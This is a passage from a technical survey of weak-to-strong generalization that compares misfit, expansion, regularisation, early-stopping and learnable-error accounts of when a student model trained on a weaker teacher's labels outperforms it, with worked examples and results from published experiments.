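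Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that a lower loss doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Suppose the student can only give one answer for a whole group of examples. The correct label is +1 for all of them, but the teacher labels 60% of them −1 and the rest +1. Under squared loss, the student learns the average label, −0.2. Its error is 1.44, compared with the teacher's 2.4, and this improvement equals the misfit of 0.96, in line with the misfit theorem. But if the sign determines the class, accuracy falls from 40% to zero, which is the same harmful majority vote that can occur under the cluster assumption.

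### How closely gain followed misfit

In the main simulations by Charikar and colleagues, a randomly initialised five-layer network generated the correct answers. The teacher used a two-layer network and the student an eight-layer one. Both networks were pretrained and then frozen, and the teacher and student each trained only a linear layer on each of 100 new tasks. The gain almost exactly equalled the misfit. The theory predicts this for any linear layer if the student can represent the truth, so the simulations mainly show that the students came close enough to representing it.

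A harder test used three datasets of molecular properties. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The teachers were eight two-layer networks of different widths, pretrained for two epochs. Charikar and colleagues conclude from their plots that misfit accurately describes the gain. However, their published tables also make it possible to calculate how much the misfit overstated the gain, and the fit is much looser on two of the datasets:

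| Dataset | Misfit minus gain, across the eight teachers | Range of student errors |
|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.04 to 0.17 | 1.07 to 1.24 |
| ESOL | 1.1 to 3.4 | 1.39 to 3.44 |
| FreeSolv | 0.09 to 6.5 | 3.84 to 10.45 |

On ESOL, the discrepancy was about as large as the student's error. For several teachers, subtracting the misfit from the teacher's error gave a negative number, which can't be an upper limit on a squared error. Charikar and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra error terms were not negligible. They also report broadly similar patterns on text, where students scored essays by English learners on six criteria and rated French reviews of public services.

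For classification, Mulgund and Pabbaraju used GPT-2 as the teacher and its medium, large and XL versions as students on four language datasets. They froze the networks, trained 100 classifiers on top of each student and reversed the usual KL objective. Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher, and larger students had more misfit and lower loss. They saw the same pattern on images with AlexNet as the teacher. On ImageNet, their stronger student exceeded the 64.2% accuracy that Burns and colleagues had reported for the same pair of networks.

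The theorem predicted the size of the gain less well. It implies that the gain should be at least as large as the misfit, apart from the error term, but in these experiments the gain was consistently smaller. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute this largely to the truth lying outside the student's set, since even students trained on clean labels had a substantial test loss. Gain and misfit matched more closely when they scored teacher and student against the predictions of the best clean-label student instead of the true labels. This supports their explanation, but the rescored gain measures progress towards another model's answers, including its mistakes. Using more classifiers also narrowed the discrepancy on every dataset except ImageNet, with diminishing returns.

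These results support using misfit as a rough guide to which student will gain more, but not as a measure of how much a student has gained on a real task.

### Choosing teachers by what the student inherits

To choose among students trained by different teachers, Charikar and colleagues suggest picking the one with the smallest difference between teacher error and misfit. This rule picked the best of the eight students on Lipop and ESOL. On FreeSolv, it picked the fourth best, which had an error of 5.00 compared with 3.84 for the best. The rule also requires the teacher's error, and anyone with enough clean labels to measure that could measure the students' errors directly.

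Li and Cai show why accuracy can be a poor basis for choosing a teacher. Suppose one teacher has an error of 2, half of it inside the student's set, and another has an error of 4, all of it outside. If the student can represent the truth, it ends up with an error of 1 from the more accurate teacher and 0 from the other. Li and Cai also tested how well accuracy predicts a teacher's value to the student, simulating 2,000 groups of ten teachers in each of two conditions. The rank correlation was 0.70 when errors pointed in random directions, and 0.34 when the share of error that the student inherits varied more sharply from teacher to teacher.

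The same problem affects the weights in a combination of teachers. A standard method gives more weight to teachers with smaller errors, which makes the combined labels as accurate as possible. Suppose that teacher A has an error of 10, of which the student inherits only 0.1, and teacher B has an error of 1, all of which the student inherits. If their errors are uncorrelated and the student can represent the truth, then:

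| Weights | Error of the combined labels | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the labels: 1/11 on A, 10/11 on B | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Best for the student: 10/11 on A, 1/11 on B | 8.27 | 0.09 |

The better student is trained on labels that are about nine times worse. Li and Cai prove that, with suitable errors, the standard weights can make the student's error in excess of $A$ larger by any factor.

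Choosing the teacher with the largest gain is also a mistake, because the student's error can still be large. A teacher whose error is 10 inside the set and 11 outside gives a gain of 11 and a student error of 10. A teacher whose error is 0.01 inside and 1 outside gives a gain of 1 and a student error of 0.01. This is a problem for Charikar and colleagues' suggestion that teachers with a large misfit might be worth seeking out.

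It is unclear how much these results matter in practice. Li and Cai's experiments are all synthetic, and their formulas require squared loss and a student whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. Full finetuning of a language model doesn't generally meet the linearity condition. It is also generally impossible to tell from unlabelled data alone which errors a student will inherit.

### More flexible students

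The misfit argument depends on the student's limits excluding the teacher's errors. This becomes less plausible as the student's set grows. A larger set represents the truth better, which lowers $A$, but it also represents more of the teacher's mistakes. For a teacher with an error of 5, a series of increasingly flexible students might look like this:

| Student's set | Clean-label error $A$ | Inherited error | Student's error | Gain |
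|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Large | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In this theory, enlarging the set of functions the student can represent never hurts when the labels are clean, but eventually does when they come from a weak teacher. A student that can represent every function copies its teacher. A fully fine-tuned large language model is probably close to that case, unless something else, such as stopping training early, keeps it from fitting the labels.

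A stronger student isn't necessarily more flexible. In the GPT-2 experiments, misfit grew with student size, although greater flexibility should have reduced it. The larger students may have had better features, which made the task easy to represent and the teacher's errors harder to represent. Some of the misfit could also have come from the penalty on large weights, or from incomplete training, because the reversed objective is difficult to minimise.

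*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea of better features through *intrinsic dimension*, the number of feature directions a model needs for a task. It cites earlier evidence that stronger pretrained models tend to need fewer. In its example, the task is to recognise a car's make. The student uses the logo, and the teacher uses the car's overall design, which takes more features to describe. Either is good enough for the task, but the teacher learned from a small set of noisy labels, so it makes errors that depend on details of the design. These errors seem random to a student that looks at logos.

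Let the student use $d_s$ directions and the teacher $d_w$, and let $d_{sw}$ measure the overlap between them. With $N$ weak labels, the share of the teacher's noise-related error that reaches the student is

$$\frac{1}{d_w}\left[d_{sw}+\frac{d_s}{N}\,(d_w-d_{sw})\right].$$

More weak labels average out the noise except in the shared directions, where the student inherits it however many labels it has. For $d_s=100$, $d_w=200$ and 1,000 weak labels, the student inherits 14.5% of the error from this noise if the overlap is 10 and 50.5% if it is 90. Simulations with these dimensions agreed with the theory, and the student outperformed its teacher at both levels of overlap. When Dong and colleagues reduced the noise until it no longer dominated, the student sometimes failed to outperform its teacher. They also trained models to estimate people's ages from photographs, using one student and five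 teachers, and found that gains were closely related to the overlap and the intrinsic dimensions.

This makes filtering more plausible for strong students, but only for errors that come from noise in the teacher's training data. For systematic errors, the theory gives only an upper limit, equal to the teacher's systematic error plus the student's approximation error. The formula $P_s(I-P_w)$ from *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, described earlier, covers these systematic errors.

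*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) avoids limits on the student's set, such as convexity. It considers the average prediction of all the teachers that could have led to a given student. If the student matches this average, its expected gain equals the expected misfit. Very large students can converge to the average under some conditions, so a larger student won't necessarily copy its teacher. But averaging removes only errors that vary among the possible teachers, so any mistake they all share remains.

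### Misfit and expansion

In the misfit theorem, limits on the functions the student can learn keep it from copying the teacher's mistakes. Under expansion, what prevents copying also depends partly on the data, because the teacher's mistakes need correctly labelled neighbours.

Both accounts fit the main comparison in the film-review experiment by Lang and colleagues. The bag-of-words student had no misfit on the labelled reviews and wasn't robust to paraphrases. The student with SentenceBERT features probably couldn't isolate the rule's two words as easily, and was more likely to treat paraphrases alike.

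The misfit and expansion accounts differ for a student flexible enough to fit every label. If training finds the best fit, the misfit is zero and the misfit theorem guarantees nothing. Expansion can still guarantee a correction if training produces a student that treats neighbours consistently, even though the same network could have learned to treat them differently. Conversely, if the teacher mislabels an isolated group, none of its members has a correctly labelled neighbour, so expansion gives no reason to expect a correction. But a student that can only draw a straight boundary may be unable to separate the group from the rest of its class, and so may label it correctly.

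The film reviews also show why disagreement is a poor substitute for misfit in classification. The SentenceBERT student disagreed with the rule more than twice as often on positive reviews as on negative ones, but clearly improved on the rule only on negative reviews. A student's rate of disagreement therefore doesn't measure its improvement in accuracy. This is consistent with the misfit theorem, which concerns average loss over all examples.

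## Noise averaging, regularisation and early stopping

A student flexible enough to copy its teacher can still become more accurate than the teacher if training stops it from fitting the weak labels exactly. A penalty on large weights, early stopping or a limited supply of weak labels can each do this. Several simple mathematical models show when these limits remove the teacher's errors and when they remove useful information instead.

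The models divide the teacher's error into bias and variance. If we trained the same kind of teacher many times, each time on a fresh sample of examples, and averaged the predictions, the *bias* would be the error that remained in the average, for instance because every such teacher lacks a relevant feature. The *variance* is how much individual teachers scatter around that average because their training samples differ. Under squared error, a teacher's expected error is its squared bias plus its variance.

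The student is trained on only one teacher's labels, so it can't average over many teachers. But it can get a similar result if the teacher's accidental errors mostly affect patterns that the student's own training suppresses.

### A ridge-regression example

Ridge regression fits a linear function by minimising the average squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. A larger penalty $\lambda$ pulls the coefficients closer to zero.

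Suppose the correct answer depends on one prominent feature, which has variance 1 and a true coefficient of 1. Another 100 minor features, each with variance 0.01, are irrelevant, and no two features are correlated. The teacher fits all 101 coefficients without a penalty, from 1,000 examples whose answers contain random noise of variance 1. Each coefficient adds about 1/1,000 to the teacher's squared error, so the total is about 0.101, nearly all of it from the irrelevant features.

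The student uses the same features and has unlimited weak labels. For a feature with variance $v$, it learns the teacher's coefficient multiplied by $v/(v+\lambda)$, so the penalty shrinks the minor features much more than the prominent one:

| Student's penalty $\lambda$ | Share kept, prominent feature | Share kept, minor features | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.101 |
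| 0.01 | 99% | 50% | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 9% | 0.010 |
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.250 |

With no penalty, the student copies the teacher, and more weak labels only make it copy more closely. With a penalty of 0.1, the student's error is a tenth of the teacher's. A penalty of 1 halves the useful coefficient, and the student does worse than the teacher.

Suppose the correct answer also depends on a feature that the teacher lacks and that is unrelated to the others. This adds a bias of 0.04 to the teacher's error. The weak labels contain no information about the missing feature, so the student's error also rises by 0.04, whatever the regularisation penalty.

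Burns and colleagues saw the same division between random and systematic errors in a third version of their science-question experiment. They randomly flipped some labels from the teacher that the student could reproduce exactly. The student averaged out these random errors but kept the teacher's systematic ones, recovering roughly the accuracy that the teacher had before the flips.

In the ridge example, the teacher could have used the penalty itself. With $\lambda=0.1$, its error would have been about 0.010, and a student that applied the same penalty again would have done worse, at 0.031. The student's gain therefore came from correcting a flaw in the teacher's training. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that a ridge student can compensate for a teacher whose penalty is too small. It also shows that a student can outperform its teacher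 if the student's penalty is better matched to the target, for example by shrinking irrelevant features more than relevant ones. In the paper's third mechanism, which goes beyond averaging, the student learns easy features of the task from the teacher and relies on its own pretraining for hard features that the teacher can't capture.

### Stopping early

Early stopping can replace the penalty, because gradient descent learns prominent features first. If the student's coefficients start at zero, then after training time $t$ it has learned a share $1-e^{-vt}$ of the teacher's coefficient for a feature with variance $v$. In the same example:

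| Training time $t$ | Share learned, prominent feature | Share learned, minor features | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.136 |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 0.0013 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.041 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.101 |

The student's error falls steeply and then rises back to the teacher's level. The minimum is lower than with any of the penalties above, because the exponential separates prominent and minor features more sharply.

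Early stopping works here only because the correct answer depends on the prominent feature. If it depended on a minor one, a student that stopped at $t=5$ would have learned 5% of what it needed. Early stopping is useful when the student learns the task faster than it learns the teacher's errors, and the weak labels don't guarantee that.

### Random-feature networks

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to two-layer networks. The first layer is set at random, and training adjusts only the second. The student has many more units than the teacher.

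This teacher trains on unlimited clean labels, so its error comes from having too few units rather than from a small sample. Much of that error behaves like variance rather than bias, because another random draw of units would produce different errors. With so few units, the teacher can't reproduce the target's main patterns without also picking up minor ones by accident. A student that stops early learns the main patterns and very little of the rest.

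Let $L_T$ and $L_S$ be the squared errors of the teacher and student, scaled so that predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1. For networks with linear units and a suitable distribution of inputs, Medvedev and colleagues prove that $L_S$ can be as small as order $L_T^2$. For ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and targets that are even polynomials, they obtain an exponent of 1.49 instead of 2. This exponent assumes that the features behave like Gaussian variables. Numerical work supports this assumption.

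Simulations used ReLU teachers with 16 to 256 units and a student with 16,384. At the best stopping time for each teacher, the student's error was roughly proportional to $L_T^{1.85}$, where $L_T$ is the teacher's error. When training converged, the student copied the teacher and the gain disappeared. Finding the best stopping time required the correct answers.

There is also a limit on the gain, and part of the argument is short. The teacher is the best fit that its units allow, which makes it a projection of the target. By Pythagoras, the mean square of its predictions is $1-L_T$. Early stopping only shrinks what the student takes from the teacher, so the student's predictions are no larger. A function whose size is at most $\sqrt{1-L_T}$ is at least $1-\sqrt{1-L_T}$ away from a target of size 1, so

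$$L_S\;\ge\;\left(1-\sqrt{1-L_T}\right)^2\;\ge\;\tfrac14L_T^2.$$

The same bound holds for a chain of students in which each labels data for the next. For a single student, Medvedev and colleagues prove a tighter bound, which is always at least $\tfrac34L_T^2$. If the teacher's error is 0.1, the student's error is at least 0.009. A teacher that has learned almost nothing can't produce a good student in these models. If the teacher's error is 0.9, a single student's error is at least 0.65, and even an endless chain of students can't reduce it below 0.47.

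The limit applies only when the teacher is a best fit. The ridge-regression teacher above was not a best fit, because noise in its training sample made its predictions too large. Its early-stopped student reached an error of 0.0013, below the limit of about 0.009 for a best-fit teacher with the same error as the ridge-regression teacher.

### Where the square comes from

In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) derive formulas for the student's bias and variance at every stopping time. As training continues, the bias falls and the variance rises.

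The formulas are easiest to follow when the student learns all of the target's patterns at the same rate. Averaged over random draws of units, a teacher with error $L_T$ predicts $1-L_T$ times the target, so its squared bias is $L_T^2$. Its variance is $L_T(1-L_T)$, and the two add up to its error $L_T$. A teacher with an error of 0.1 has a squared bias of only 0.01 and a variance of 0.09.

Most of the variance lies in patterns that the student learns after the target. A student that stops training after learning the target but before learning these patterns avoids nearly all of the variance and has an error of about $L_T^2$. By these formulas, no stopping time can give an error below $L_T^2$ for any target.

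For ReLU networks with inputs on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the patterns are waves of increasing degree, and patterns of degree $k$ take about $d^{k+1}$ time to learn. In 100 dimensions, patterns of degree 4 take about 10,000 times as long as those of degree 2, so the window for stopping can be very wide if the teacher has enough units to learn the whole target. The window closes when the student starts learning the patterns at the limit of the teacher's capacity, where most of the teacher's error lies.

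The results for ReLU networks assume that the formulas accurately describe real random networks in high dimensions. The formulas closely matched simulations with 8 to 28 dimensions.

Early stopping can be of limited help when the target mixes several degrees. In one example, most of the target has degree 2 and a small part has degree 4, and the teacher has only enough units for degree 2. The teacher's error is of order $1/d$, which is small in high dimensions, but almost all of it comes from the part the teacher can't represent. The student reduces this error by at most a constant factor, no matter when training stops.

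In a second example, the teacher can learn both parts, but the student takes so long to learn the small part that it also learns the teacher's mistakes about the large one. The best possible student then has an error of order $L_T^{5/3}$ instead of $L_T^2$. Each part alone has a stopping time that gives the full gain, but no single time works for both.

### Faster improvement than the teacher

In practice, teachers have a limited number of clean labels. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study teachers and students that both use random features and a ridge penalty. They ask whether the student can have a better *scaling law* than the teacher, meaning that its error falls faster as the teacher's number of clean labels, $n$, grows.

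A student's error can fall faster than its teacher's as the teacher's training set grows, if the teacher fits too many patterns. Fitting $k$ patterns from $n$ noisy labels gives a variance of about $k/n$. If the teacher effectively fits $n^{0.8}$ patterns, its variance falls only as $n^{-0.2}$. In one case covered by the theory, the variance of the $k$th pattern is proportional to $1/k^2$ and its coefficient in the target is proportional to $k^{-3/2}$. The best number of patterns to fit is then about $n^{1/3}$. With enough features and weak labels, the error of a student that fits this many falls as $n^{-2/3}$. If the teacher trains on a million labels, its error is about 0.06 and the student's is about 0.0001, ignoring constant factors.

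According to Wu and colleagues, a student can have a better scaling law than its teacher only if it effectively fits fewer patterns, though it may have many more features. If variance dominates the teacher's error, a suitable choice of penalty and size always gives the student a better scaling law. The student can reach the best possible rate even when the teacher's error doesn't fall at all with more data. In some cases, the student also has a better scaling law when bias dominates.

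However, if the teacher has the best possible penalty and size, the student can't improve on the teacher's scaling law, though this doesn't rule out a gain by a constant factor. How much a student can gain by averaging therefore depends on how badly its teacher's training was tuned. The formulas closely matched experiments with random features on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, but neither the theory nor the experiments cover finetuning a pretrained network.

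The noise can also come from the training algorithm. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear models that see each training example once. In this setting, the student filters out errors that the teacher picked up from the random choice and order of its training examples.

### Students that fit every weak label

Neither a penalty nor early stopping is necessary. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a student that fits all its weak labels exactly. The correct label depends on the sign of a single hidden direction in the data, and both models choose the smallest coefficients that fit their training labels. The student's features include all of the teacher's, so it could copy the teacher, but those features give more weight to the hidden direction than the teacher's do.

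In this model, as the teacher's training sample grows and the number of features grows even faster, the teacher's accuracy approaches 50%, no better than guessing. The student's accuracy approaches either 50% or 100%, depending on how many weak labels it has. Each label is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, but this small advantage adds up over many labels. The student also fits the wrong labels, but it does so by spreading tiny coefficients over a huge number of minor features, which has little effect on new examples (*benign overfitting*).

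The result can hold despite the limit for random-feature networks, where a nearly useless teacher can't produce a good student, partly because a classifier needs only the correct sign. Its outputs can be much too small and still classify every example correctly. Wu and Sahai also assume that the student's features favour the correct direction, whereas random features don't favour it any more in the student than in the teacher.

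*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* removes this advantage too. In its first model, the teacher and student are linear regressions with the same features and training rule. Both train without a penalty until they fit their labels exactly. The student can still outperform the teacher if its number of weak labels, $m$, is in the right range.

Here, the shortage of labels regularises the student as a penalty would. When the number of weakly labelled examples $m$ is less than the number of features $p$, many sets of coefficients fit the weak labels, and the student uses the set with the smallest norm. This removes every component of the teacher's coefficients that is orthogonal to all $m$ examples. With $p$ or more examples, the student can only reproduce the teacher.

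A simple case shows why this needs features of unequal variance. Let all features have the same variance, and let the teacher be unbiased, with an error of $V$. Let $S$ be the error from predicting zero everywhere. On average, the student keeps a share $m/p$ of both the useful signal and the noise, so

$$\text{student's error}=\left(1-\frac mp\right)S+\frac mp\,V.$$

This is below $V$ only if $S$ is below $V$, in which case predicting zero would be even better. With unequal variances, the student's examples lie mostly along the prominent features. If the signal is also concentrated along those features, the student can keep more of the signal than of the noise.

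The student learns too little if the number of weak labels, $m$, is too small, and also learns the noise if $m$ is too large. It can outperform the teacher in one interval of $m$, at every $m$ below $p$, or in two separate intervals, depending on how noisy the teacher's data are and how quickly the variances fall from one feature to the next.

The second model in the paper gives the student more random features than the teacher. Whichever is scarcer, weak labels or the student's features, determines how much of the teacher's error the student filters out. When weak labels are scarcer, the student outperforms the teacher only if the number of labels lies within a bounded interval. When features are scarcer, the student needs more than a certain number of them to outperform the teacher, and more weak labels help.

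In the first model, the student can gain without the structural advantages that earlier theories give it, so those advantages can be sufficient for a gain but are not necessary. A gain alone is therefore not evidence that the student has more knowledge than its teacher. A useful control would be to train a fresh copy of the teacher's network on the same weak labels. If the copy gains as much as the strong student, averaging may be enough to explain the result.

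The model is linear, so its thresholds don't carry over to language models. But the paper cites a study of trained language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually pushed the gain towards zero, even with a large difference in capacity.

### Training curves of language models

The early-stopping theory predicts that a student's accuracy will rise at first and then fall as it learns the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues saw this when they tracked accuracy during training on ChatGPT's reward-modelling data. Accuracy often began to fall well before the end of the first epoch when the student was much larger than the teacher, but usually rose throughout training when the two were close in size.

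In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises training examples after seeing them repeatedly. These students had seen each example at most once, so repetition can't explain the fall. They were learning something about the teacher's labels that carried over to new examples.

To measure the cost, Burns and colleagues used clean labels to find the point in training at which each student was most accurate:

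| Task | Comparison | Extra PGR from stopping at the best point |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | End of training | about 5 points |
| Language tasks | End of training | 15 points |
| Language tasks | Stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest | 10 points |

Stopping by clean labels is impractical, because the student is supposed to learn without them. The figures also slightly overstate the benefit, since the highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck. On language tasks, stopping by weak labels achieved about 5 of the 15 points. This is unsurprising, because the student's agreement with the teacher can keep rising as it learns the teacher's mistakes.

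On reward modelling, a 5-point gain is large because PGR is usually about 10%. Combining the best stopping point with generative finetuning (extra training on the text of the answers) raised PGR to about 30–40%.

The curves support the idea that students learn the task before they learn the teacher's errors, but they don't show that those errors are variance. A misconception shared by every teacher of that size would produce the same curve if the student learned it more slowly than the task. Burns and colleagues also trained students on correct labels with random flips, and accuracy often improved throughout training. The fall in accuracy therefore seems to require errors that follow a pattern, but a fixed teacher's errors can follow a pattern whether they come from its training sample or its limited ability.

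Training several teachers of the same size on different samples of clean labels could separate the two. Errors that differ from teacher to teacher are variance, and errors that they all make are bias. If averaging explains the gain, students should correct variance errors much more often than bias errors.

### Why ordinary regularisation did not help

If overfitting to weak labels costs up to 15 points of PGR, standard methods against overfitting should recover some of it. Burns and colleagues tried several in preliminary experiments:

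| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger weight decay | Shrinks the network's weights during training | No significant improvement |
| Dropout | Switches off random parts of the network during training | No significant improvement |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | Allows only a restricted kind of change to each layer | No improvement at any rank they tried |
| Generalised cross-entropy | Uses a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels | No improvement |
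| Random noise added to weak labels | Makes the teacher harder to imitate | Student imitated the teacher less well, but was no more accurate in the end |
| Weight averaging | Averages the weights over the course of training | No improvement |

Better tuning might have helped, but the results are evidence against a simple version of the theory, in which any constraint on the student improves the student's performance.

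The ridge example suggests why slowing or limiting learning isn't enough on its own. The penalty helped because it shrank the accidental coefficients far more than the useful one. A method that slows the learning of both equally delays the peak in accuracy without raising it. The experiment with added label noise fits this description, since the student copied the teacher less but apparently no more selectively. Dropout and weight decay aren't guaranteed to suppress a teacher's mistakes more than its correct answers.

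The baseline already had some regularisation. On language tasks, students trained for at most two epochs and stopped according to held-out weak labels. In the ridge example, applying a good penalty twice was worse than applying it once.

A third possibility is that variance accounted for only a small part of these teachers' errors. The teachers were pretrained models finetuned on clean labels, and their mistakes may have come mainly from a small model's limited capability, which averaging would not remove. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

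The confidence loss, which adds the student's own guesses to its training targets, was more successful. When the gap between supervisor and student was large on language tasks, stopping at the best point rather than by weak labels gained 15 points under plain training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. The method reduces the weak labels' influence specifically where the student confidently disagrees with them, rather than restraining the student in general.

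Burns and colleagues add that their large students were surprisingly bad at imitating the weak labels, even without extra regularisation. They suggest that regularisation could matter more when a student can fit its teacher's labels well.

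## Errors the student can learn, and copying

Each explanation so far depends on something that keeps the student from fitting the teacher's mistakes. Without it, they all predict that a student trained for long enough will copy the teacher, if the mistakes follow a pattern the student can represent and no correct labels on neighbouring examples contradict that pattern. Mistakes of this kind are *learnable errors*.

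*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a definition that covers most of these cases. It concerns an evaluator who marks an agent's answers, but it works equally well for a teacher and a student. Let $x$ be everything the student can see about a question. The teacher makes a learnable mistake if, given $x$, the teacher's most likely answer differs from the most likely true answer:

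$$\arg\max_a P(\text{teacher answers }a\mid x)\;\ne\;\arg\max_a P(\text{truth is }a\mid x).$$

Random label flips don't meet this condition, as long as the right answer remains the most likely label. A real teacher's mistakes can meet it. The teacher is a fixed function of the input, so a student that sees the whole input and can learn any function could predict every mistake.

Suppose a teacher is right on short questions and wrong on long ones. Each theory offers a way for the student to correct these mistakes, and each way can fail:

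| Theory | How the student could correct the mistakes | How this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster assumption | Long and short questions share a group, and the short ones outvote the long ones | Long questions form their own group in the student's representation |
| Expansion | Long questions have shorter paraphrases with correct labels, and the student answers both alike | The paraphrases are just as long, or the student's answer changes with length |
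| Co-training | The student can't see how long a question is | Student and teacher read the same text |
| Misfit | No function the student can learn depends on length in this way | The student can easily represent length |
| Early stopping | The student learns the task before it learns the effect of length | Length is a prominent feature, so the student learns its effect first |

One of these may be enough to prevent copying, so the student copies the teacher's errors only if all of them fail. For example, a student that can easily represent length might still correct the teacher if training stops early.

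In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu and colleagues show that more weak labels reduce only the part of the student's error that comes from fitting the labels imperfectly. A feature missing from the teacher still limits the student, even if the student could have learned to use it from clean labels.

### Equal error rates, different patterns

The SciQ experiment by Burns and colleagues directly tests this prediction, because they controlled how easily the student could reproduce the teacher. Students hardly improved on teachers they could reproduce exactly, but when the labels had random errors, students became much more accurate than the labels.

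The students that could reproduce their teachers agreed with them on far more questions than the teachers got right. Agreement still fell short of 100%, probably because the students were trained on only 13,000 labelled questions, with a light penalty on large weights.

When Burns and colleagues added random flips to such a teacher's labels, the student recovered roughly the teacher's original accuracy. To see why, suppose a teacher is right on 80% of two-way questions, and we flip 20% of its labels at random. The share of correct labels falls to

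$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68.$$

The teacher's original answer is still the most likely label for every question, so a student with enough data learns that answer and reaches 80%. The student is then 12 points more accurate than its labels, but it has not corrected any of the teacher's own mistakes.

In a second set of experiments, Burns and colleagues finetuned language models on six sets of weak labels for each task. The first came from an ordinary weak teacher. They made the others from clean labels, flipping enough of them to match the teacher's error rate:

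| Pattern | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Weak teacher | Examples the small model gets wrong |
| Random | A random selection |
| Longest | The longest examples |
| Shortest | The shortest examples |
| Uncertain | Examples on which the ceiling model is least confident |
| Confidently correct | Examples the ceiling model gets right with the most confidence |

The students' accuracy varied widely across these patterns, although the labels were equally accurate in each. A theory that uses only the teacher's error rate can't explain the variation.

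The patterns also produced different training curves. The student learned the errors on the longest examples much faster than it learned a real weak teacher's errors. This fits the early-stopping theory, because a rule based on length is so simple that the student may have little time to learn the task before it learns the errors.

Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found that timing also matters in a mathematical model where a linear convolutional network teaches a two-layer nonlinear one. When data are plentiful, the student corrects labels early in training, but training for too long can then make the student worse.

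Burns and colleagues caution that it is trivial to construct errors from which a student generalises well. Random noise is one example, but it doesn't resemble the mistakes people would make when supervising a superhuman model. Their experiments show that the pattern of errors affects how well the student generalises, but do not determine which pattern human errors follow.

### Writing the teacher's answer into the question

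In an extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the teacher's answer trivial to copy. They ended every example with text such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", choosing "correct" or "incorrect" to match the weak label, so the student no longer had to work out how to predict the teacher's label.

| | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
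| Plain training | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

With plain training, the gain almost completely disappeared. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks but did not help on most, which may be why its average gain is small compared with the spread across tasks.

The added sentence removes every protection in the first table. It gives the student the teacher's view of the example in a form that is easy to represent and quick to learn. Changing one word in it changes the label the student is trained to predict, so a student that fits the labels can't be robust to that change. The sentence doesn't alter the clean labels, the original questions or the student's pretrained knowledge of the subject, so having the right knowledge isn't enough to protect a student from copying.

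The test can't show how often a student would discover the teacher's pattern without such help. Normally the student has to infer from the question which mistake a smaller model would make, and that can be harder than answering correctly.

### Teachers with a biased training set

Later experiments use biases that arise in ordinary datasets. A *spurious correlation* is a pattern that holds for most training examples but has nothing to do with the right answer. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A classifier can do well on these majority groups by using the background, but it will do badly on the minority whose background doesn't match.

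Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study what happens when the minority's share differs between the teacher's and the student's training data. In their theory, both models can represent the task, and the teacher's errors come from noise in its small training sample. Let $m_T$, $m_S$ and $m$ be the minority's share of the teacher's data, the student's data and the test data, respectively. Let $p$ be one plus the number of features the teacher uses to describe an example's group, and let $G$ measure how far apart the groups lie in those features.

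The formulas are simplest if the student has unlimited weak labels and describes the groups in a way that doesn't overlap with the teacher's. Up to a common factor, the squared errors are then

$$\text{teacher's error}=p+G\,(m-m_T)^2,\qquad \text{student's error}=1+G\,(m_S-m_T)^2.$$

A fitted regression is most reliable near the centre of its training data. The student doesn't have the teacher's group features, so in effect it averages the teacher's predictions over its own mix of groups. If this mix is centred where the teacher is less reliable, the student inherits a larger error.

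When $p=2$, $G=20$, the test set is balanced ($m=0.5$) and the teacher's minority share is 0.4, the teacher's error is 2.2. If the student's data also have a minority share of 0.4, the student's error is 1. If that share is 0.1, the student's error is 2.8, and it does worse than its teacher however many weak labels it has.

Liu and colleagues then trained classifiers on top of frozen image models, using four datasets with spurious correlations. When the teacher's data were balanced, students gained more if their own data contained more of the minority group. When the teacher's data were skewed, students with equally skewed data gained, but the gain shrank as the students' data became more balanced. Balancing only the student's data can therefore reduce the gain, because the teacher then labels more examples of the kind it handles badly.

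As a remedy, they retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, using generalised cross-entropy, a loss that had not helped Burns and colleagues on language tasks. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the teacher's data were skewed and the student's were balanced, the confident examples included fewer from the minority, so selecting them made the student's data more like the teacher's. The remedy worked less well when they kept all the examples, so the loss accounts for only part of the improvement.

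### Teachers working on unfamiliar data

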